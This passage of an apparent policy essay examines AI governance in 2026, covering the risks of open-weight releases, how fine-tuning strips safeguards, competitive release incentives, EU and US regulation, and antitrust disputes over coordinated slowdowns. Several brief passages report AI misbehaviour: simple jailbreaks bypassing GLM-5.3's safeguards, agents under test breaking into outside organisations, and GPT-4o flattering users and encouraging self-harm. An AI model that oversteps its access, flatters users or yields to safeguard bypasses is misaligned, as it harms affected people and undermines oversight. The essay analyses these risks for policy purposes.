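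The supply of good evaluators is also small. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Six evaluators working full time at Anthropic can't assess the other three companies at the same time. More money could pay for more staff, but training them takes time, and some of the tests they would need do not exist yet. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

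## Can open-weight release be governed when copies cannot be recalled?

Open-weight release can be governed only in part, and mostly before the release happens. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the copies back, so later rules can only restrict some of the people who use the model. Researchers have found a promising way to keep dangerous biology knowledge out of open-weight models, but no one has shown that it works for hacking, a major worry about the open models of 2026. If one developer withholds its model's weights, a rival may release a similar model within a few months.

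### More like a chemical spill than a well

Economists would class released weights as a public good, though the term doesn't imply that they are beneficial. The developer can't stop anyone from using them, and unlike a common-pool resource, they never run short however many people download them.

Garrido-Merchán argues that weights can still be a commons, because the capacity to host them, document them and defend their licenses is limited. This is right about upkeep, and a group that maintains an open model needs rules for sharing that work. But those rules would not stop an outsider from using the model to break into a bank.

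Releasing open weights is more like a factory spilling a chemical into an aquifer than a farmer pumping too much water from it. One party acts, everyone who drinks the water bears the result, and nobody can get the chemical out again. Unlike the chemical, though, the weights are something a great many people want.

A rule against releasing dangerous model weights can also fail after fewer violations than a limit on using a shared resource. If nine of ten similar farmers obey a pumping limit, the aquifer still gets about nine-tenths of the benefit. But if one of ten developers releases a dangerous model, everyone can download it, even if the other nine hold back similar ones. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

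### What people gain and lose from release

Even opponents of Chinese AI models accept that low cost is a good argument for open weights. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. A company that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't depend on a supplier that can raise the price or close its account.

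Supporters also value outside research and a wider spread of power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep studying it without the developer's permission, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

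Chinese developers release model weights partly because doing so brings them attention, investors and talent, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. They are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. A developer needs fewer chips if users run the model on their own hardware, so US export controls may be giving Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights.

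The first argument for restraint is that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues add that developers can't monitor how people use such models, and that anyone can switch off a separate filter or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

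### How much danger does one release add?

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond that already posed by search engines, closed models and earlier open models. If a model only repeats what is in textbooks, its marginal risk is close to zero.

Whether open-weight release can be governed depends on what rivals will do next. Suppose a model would let criminals do an extra $10 million of damage a month, and a rival will release an equally capable one in six months. Releasing now would add about $60 million of damage, because after six months the criminals would have the rival's model anyway.

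A regulator who applies the test to one release at a time can approve a large increase in danger. If ten successive releases each increase the damage people can do by 5%, each step looks minor, but the total increase is 63%. The regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from the previous November and February. The institute estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry describes an index on which Z.ai's next model,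 GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The House chairs wrote that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. These estimates suggest that the lead is still roughly six months, and the chairs' stronger point is that a lead of that length may not be safe.

The marginal risk of an open-weight release can be large even if closed models had similar abilities six months earlier, because safeguards and access limits restricted the use of those models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported similar abilities in the open-weight model GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's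 safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. A criminal who could not use Mythos Preview in April could therefore get similar help from GLM-5.3 in September.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and failing with simple techniques doesn't prove that determined attackers would fail too. But others have also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged the safeguards and security of the earlier GLM-5.2 "mixed" in its *Assessment of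 Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

There is less evidence about actual attacks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House chairs, citing public reports, say that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's limits. Both cases show that criminals want such models, but not how much the criminals could have done without them. Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so a full account of marginal risk would subtract the attacks that this prevents.

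### Safeguards that survive a download

A safeguard has to be in the weights to survive release. Developers usually add one near the end of training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Users can undo this with fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own. Casper and colleagues report that even the toughest such defenses hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside testers attack them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

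In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several models from scratch on the same text, but for some models they first removed documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers made a list of key terms and dropped the 8.4% of documents in the main training phase that contained two or more of them. For the short final phase, one version of the filter also used a small model to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

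They measured the result with questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the usual multiple-choice version right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess without reading them. On a harder version that didn't show the answer options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on subjects other than biology did not measurably drop.

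O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many businesses do for ordinary reasons, quickly undid some of the safeguards added after training but did not affect the filtering.

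This is the best result so far for a safeguard in open weights, but it has limits. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a well-funded group could try far more. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, and none of the defenses in the study withstood the strongest combination of attacks. The study also tested small models' knowledge of facts, not whether a large model could help someone carry out a plan.

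Later work has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking may be the hardest case because attacking and protecting a program require largely the same knowledge.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems across five areas: filtering, training methods that resist tampering, tests of what a model can do after tampering, staged release, and ways to trace copies. They believe gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Such tests are still crude, but developers can already run them, and one that doesn't is skipping a known precaution.

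A better filter would not help if developers don't want one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practice. The model beat two leading American models on one benchmark. Z.ai wanted the ability as a selling point and presumably to help defenders.

### Why hold back if a rival won't?

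Companies in several countries now publish the weights of their models. The Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi series. OpenAI has released gpt-oss in the United States, and Mistral publishes open weights in France. The House chairs found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers want, so restraint by American developers alone would do little to limit what people can download.

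An example with invented numbers shows how this affects even a conscientious developer. Releasing a model would bring $100 million in benefits to the developer and its users. The release would do $300 million of harm if no similar model were available, but would add only $20 million of harm if a rival had released one.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of releasing | $100 million | $100 million |
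| Harm that the release adds | $300 million | $20 million |
| Net result | −$200 million | +$80 million |

The farmers who shared an aquifer did better by pumping no matter what the others did. This developer, which counts every dollar of harm, does better by holding back as long as its rival does too, so two such developers could keep an agreement without fines if they trusted each other. If it thinks the chance of a similar release is *q*, it expects to net −200 + 280*q* million dollars by releasing, so it will release once *q* is above about 71%. Ten rivals, each with an independent 12% chance of releasing, would bring *q* to 72%. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders would release regardless of *q*.

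The marginal-risk test can thus weaken restraint. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk because others are about to release similar models, and expecting this of one another leads them to release.

Holding a model back still gives defenders time. During the months when only trusted defenders had Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, but that would have been harder if attackers had got the model on the same day. The time is getting shorter if UK AISI is right that the gap has narrowed.

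### The House chairs' report

House chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar began their investigation in April 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they focused on the Chinese models' origins, data and training, and on how companies acquire them. They also asked whether US strategy does enough to keep American companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The companies they examined were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). These companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

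The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it and similar equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than radio equipment, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Replacing a model can take months by their account, much less time than replacing the Huawei equipment took, so finding the models may be the harder task.

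Their 12 recommendations, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports, include:

- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- testing Chinese models systematically
- building up American open-weight models

These remedies address some dangers better than others. Banning federal contractors from using Chinese models could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden flaws in important systems. It would not affect criminals who work outside federal contracts, such as the person who attacked the South Korean banks. More American open models would give companies an alternative to depending on Chinese ones, but criminals could download them too, so misuse could get worse unless the new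 models have safeguards that last.

The chairs also warn that Beijing could tighten its terms once companies depend on Chinese models, and some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them even if Beijing objects, because nobody can switch off its copy. It would lose future versions, which matters a great deal while models improve this quickly.

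Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the report and told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money up front. Chinese state media had already criticized a related bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress advanced in September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill as promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) accuses Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. Global Times has an obvious interest here, but a rule based on a model's nationality does miss dangerous models from other countries.

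### What each option needs from other countries

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness | Needed from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developers give access to a few users, then more, and publish the weights last | It helps only if the developer will stop after a bad result | Nothing at first, but a foreign rival's release ends the benefit of waiting |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm done with their models | Victims must trace the harm to one model, and the developer must be able to pay | Courts that enforce foreign judgments, unless the developer has assets in the victim's country |
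| Standards agreed among developers | Developers promise to filter data and test against tampering before release | One refusal can undo much of the benefit | Capable developers everywhere must join |
| Procurement bans | Governments refuse to buy products that contain certain models | Criminals and most private users are unaffected | Nothing, though allies could widen the effect |
| Licensing | Developers need a government permit to publish the most capable models | Officials need a reliable test of danger | Similar permits wherever a capable developer could work |

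Staged release is the easiest option to start, and Z.ai has tried it. According to Axios, the company first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to the headline of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That gave some defenders a head start. But when Fasano and colleagues tested the model in late September, its safeguards were still easy to get past. A delay makes a release safer only if someone has decided in advance which test results would stop the release.

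Liability works better for a closed model, which one company runs and can keep records of. Many people, often in several countries, may handle an open-weight model before someone does harm with it. A court would have to divide the blame among the original developer, whoever removed the safeguards and the person who used the result. Researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's weights which earlier models it was built from, which could help courts assign blame and help check a bill of materials. But these methods require the attacker's copy, which investigators may never obtain.

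Antitrust officials would be as suspicious of an agreement on standards as they were of the fishing unions' agreements, and the developers who joined it would need a way to check one another's training data. They could start with tests of how well a model resists tampering, since anyone can repeat those tests once the weights are public. The repeated tests would come too late to stop that release, but they would expose a developer that cheated before it released another model.

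Licensing could prevent the most harm, but it also requires the most cooperation from other governments. An American permit requirement would not have stopped the release of GLM-5.3. The chairs also report that Chinese developers have used fake accounts to collect the outputs of closed American models and copy their abilities. If so, even keeping weights secret only slows the spread of those abilities.

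China could stop its companies from publishing weights, as Webster points out, but has chosen not to. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead Beijing to restrict releases, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches China's internet closely. The models Beijing had allowed by then were not the strongest at hacking. Webster notes that American and British officials had rated top Chinese models well behind, citing *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. By November, according to the House chairs, Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

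## Should AI have one regulator or many centers of authority?

The case for one regulator is strong where a single AI failure could be catastrophic, but no existing body has authority over every developer. Many authorities govern AI instead, including the European Union, US states, national institutes and the companies themselves. Some work together, and others are trying to overrule one another. Most of their powers are so new that there is little evidence about which ones make AI safer.

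### Lessons from older international bodies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for lessons in trade, climate and arms treaties. They call a system centralized if one global institution oversees a whole set of issues, and they treat centralization as a matter of degree.

A central body can settle conflicts between goals. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone but warm the climate. No institution had authority over both problems, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase these gases down. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has much more authority in its field. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules, which may have held back environmental protection.

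One body is also cheaper to run and to attend than several. Small countries and charities can't send people to every meeting, and each new AI body has to hire from the same small pool of experts.

A central body can also limit forum shopping, in which a country or company chooses whichever body suits it. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body that favored developing countries, and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners can do this too, as they did when UN talks on landmines stalled and they helped create a separate treaty that banned the mines.

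However, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues also described slow UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, governments in those talks agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules, after 13 years of discussion, but had not yet decided whether the rules would be binding.

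A central body may also be too brittle to adapt when circumstances change. Capture is a danger under either arrangement. Lobbyists need to win over only one central regulator, but when there are many forums, a rich company can afford to send people to all of them while its critics can't. In California's San Joaquin Valley, the largest farms gained control of many small local bodies.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the degree of centralization, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

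### When a second authority helps

Recent work mostly favors polycentric governance, which has many centers of authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI rules, and that networks of governments, companies and civil society may suit the problem better. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights but differ on the rest. It also claims that overlapping authorities make governance more resilient because one can catch problems that another misses. Harré adds that scattered veto points make the whole system harder to capture, but notes that researchers still need standard measures for comparing such arrangements. These sources argue about how polycentric governance should work, but none reports that it has made AI safer.

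Whether a second regulator adds safety depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each regulator wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get out | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Five regulators, and any one can block a release | 0.03% | 41% |
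| Five regulators, and approval from any one is enough | 67% | 0.001% |

The second row describes a medicine that needs separate approval in each country where it is sold, assuming that a sale in any country puts people in all of them at risk and that the seller gives up after one refusal. An open-weight model is closer to the third row, because people everywhere can download it once a single country allows its release. Adding regulators can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous. More regulators also improve safety less than the second row suggests if they all rely on the same flawed test, because they will make the same mistakes.

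### Who regulates AI now

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from uses it bans to uses it hardly regulates. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules. The EU amended the law in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

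| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties, with fines |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
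| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates |

The high-risk rules were due much earlier, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. The delay was partly technical, because nobody can comply with a standard that does not exist, and partly political, because officials chose to set the deadlines before they had the standards.

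The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while member states supervise most high-risk uses. Each state had to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only 8 of the 27 had reported one to the Commission by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law that December. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.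 An executive order can't repeal a state law, so those laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

Companies write rules for themselves too. A typical safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A company can rewrite its own framework, and OpenAI has said it might do so if a rival is less careful.

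National institutes such as UK AISI and the US government's CAISI test models mostly by agreement with developers. They supply expertise that regulators lack, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a release.

### Do these authorities take account of one another?

To judge whether a collection of AI bodies is organizing itself, Cihon and colleagues suggested asking whether the bodies' rules contradict one another, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps that nobody covers.

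Separate authorities already cooperate to some extent. UK AISI and CAISI assessed a Chinese model together in 2026. New York's governor presented that state's law as building on California's, and California's law allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. Representatives of EU member states sit on the European AI Board, whose September 2026 agenda covered enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation on market surveillance, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

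The federal government and the states are in open conflict over AI regulation. Such conflict can be consistent with polycentric governance, since Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues counted taking disputes to a central body as one way for separate authorities to behave as a system. A court that decides which state rules may stand would be such a body. A blanket federal override would instead remove the states as centers of authority, and would leave nothing in their place unless a federal law replaced the state rules.

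The third question is the hardest for the present system. In summer 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's law covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. California's law covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But when UK AISI's own test went wrong in July, the institute investigated the incident itself.

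The EU's institutions take account of one another, and so do the British and American institutes. American state and federal authorities do so partly through conflict. The leading AI powers' rules mostly just coexist, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to work under another's.

### Have pledges and laws changed anything?

The best-known study of voluntary pledges found mixed results. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

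A company that scored zero there wasn't necessarily careless, because it may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. But it shows that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, and so can't easily punish one that hasn't. Companies can also be late in keeping public promises. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later.

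European enforcement has only just started. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, 2026, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

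The summer's break-ins tested these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office has asked developers whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

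In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall could not remove copies of model weights that people have already downloaded. By early December no fines or recalls had been reported. The formal requests may get regulators better information than goodwill did, but it is still unknown whether they have made any test or product safer.

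Developers have also responded to the EU's rules by choosing how to comply. The Commission offers a voluntary code of practice as a convenient way to do so. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These decisions show a preference for looser commitments, but they do not show that either company broke the law, because developers may meet their legal duties in other ways.

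Differing state laws are harder to study. In the Mojave Desert, researchers could compare farms on either side of a boundary, but an AI developer usually offers the same model in California and Texas. A strict law in one state may therefore change what users get everywhere, leaving no unregulated state for comparison. Researchers could instead compare the same developer before and after a law took effect, or large developers with those just below the law's size limits. California's main duties for the largest developers began only in January 2026, so a lasting effect would still be hard to detect. Researchers can easily count published frameworks, but a useful study would need data on near misses, delayed releases and safety spending, which companies rarely publish.

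A law that relies on a company's own framework can be difficult to enforce, partly because the company has some incentive to leave the framework vague. In an early complaint in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards did not apply to that model and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

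### May rivals agree to slow down?

Long-lasting commons usually depend on governments accepting their users' right to make their own rules. For AI, Garrido-Merchán interprets this as legal recognition of bodies such as data trusts, cooperatives and foundations. In September 2026, a dispute began over whether some of the world's most powerful companies should have a similar right.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing their progress for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, arguing that slower progress reduces the value of subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

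Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But the complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the staff are right, competition discourages the only kind of restraint that the plaintiffs would allow without the government's help. A court still has to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

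Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said that the work need not wait for an exemption or a new law. The two positions are compatible if companies start with tasks that carry little legal risk. Sharing news of a security flaw carries less risk than agreeing to delay new models, because a delay reduces what companies can sell, at least for a while.

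Schnabel and Crane (2026) had already argued in August, in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defense bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

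Antitrust officials were also suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration dismissed the exemption request as a way for the leading AI companies to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another US official was more open and wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

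Regulators could also explain what existing antitrust law allows, without granting an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that existing principles can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation, so no exemption is needed. The experts also considered whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

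Guidance would help with official investigations, but it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. American law lets private plaintiffs sue over antitrust violations and claim three times their losses, whatever the agencies think. An exemption would give much more protection, but a broad one might also shelter rivals who agreed to cut back on safety testing, leaving outsiders with even less protection than they have now.

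An alternative, based on co-management, is for companies to propose and publish a joint limit. A public body could approve it for a fixed period after hearing from customers and others the limit might affect. The government would then be responsible for the restraint, as Kansas is for the Sheridan 6 limit. This would need a new law and take longer than a direct agreement between chief executives. It would also depend on officials who can tell a safety measure from an attempt to keep out smaller rivals.

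### A backstop can be weak or strong

Agreements among users work better when a government can step in if they fail, but that power can be too weak to matter. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that outside evaluators would need no license under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

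The burden of proof may matter more than the size of any penalty. With evidence as inconclusive as METR's October review of Anthropic, a government could not prove that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, and a developer could not prove that the model was safe. Because testing cannot settle the question, the side that bears the burden of proof would lose, so the main decision is which side should bear it.

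| Design choice | Weaker backstop | Stronger backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Officials must show an imminent catastrophe | The developer must show that the risk is acceptably low |
| Evaluators | Anyone may evaluate, without a license | Officials license evaluators and choose who examines each model |
| Timing | Officials must win in court before they can block a release | Officials can pause a release at once, and the developer can appeal |
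| State laws | Federal law replaces them | Federal law sets a minimum, and states can require more |

The leaked bill was at the weaker end on the first three choices. It would only partly override state laws, but combining an override with weak federal power is risky because it removes other authorities that might have caught a mistake.

A stronger backstop could let officials block a useful model out of excessive caution or threaten a company for political reasons. A court hearing protects against both. A short pause with a quick appeal would keep some of that protection without forcing officials to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. California's groundwater law, by contrast, makes the state wait a year or more before it can limit pumping, which could be much too long for an AI model.

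Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill in September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million. If delaying a product would cost a company $1 million a day, paying the penalty for one violation would be cheaper than complying, unless the board could also stop the release.

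### Does AI meet the conditions that helped with water?

The groundwater users who managed to limit their pumping tended to have some or all of four advantages, and leading AI developers have each of these only partly.

| Condition | Example from water | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | Meters on wells in Sheridan 6 | Partly: data centers can record chip time, but no agreed test measures danger |
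| Few and similar users | About 30 pumpers in the Raymond Basin | Few, but not similar |
| A credible threat of harsher rules | California's threat to put groundwater basins on probation | Partly in the EU, weakly in the United States, and not at all for all developers together |
| Binding enforcement | Courts that enforced each user's share in southern California | Started in the EU and California, but nothing binds every leading developer |

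The second condition is less favorable than it looks. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, but some sell access while others publish their weights, and American and Chinese developers answer to rival governments. A company leading the race also has different reasons to accept a pause than one that is catching up. These differences are harder to measure than those among pumpers in the Raymond Basin, which could be measured in acre-feet.

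Washington's threats to regulate AI have weakened. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A company is less likely to accept a voluntary limit if it expects no law to follow when it refuses. The EU's powers are more credible on paper, and using one successfully would make its next threat more believable.

Many successful water users could also replace the water they gave up, for example with supplies from the Colorado River. An AI company that pauses gets no substitute for the lost time. Governments could offer one, for instance by buying safety research or giving careful developers priority for public computing, but this would cost money and favor companies that are already large.

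These conditions are easier to meet in an agreement within the EU or the United States than in a worldwide one. People can also build two of them, measurement and enforcement, rather than wait for them.

### If one failure could be catastrophic

The best argument for central control concerns catastrophes, where the chance of even one mistake matters most. For most harms, the number of mistakes matters more than how they are spread out.

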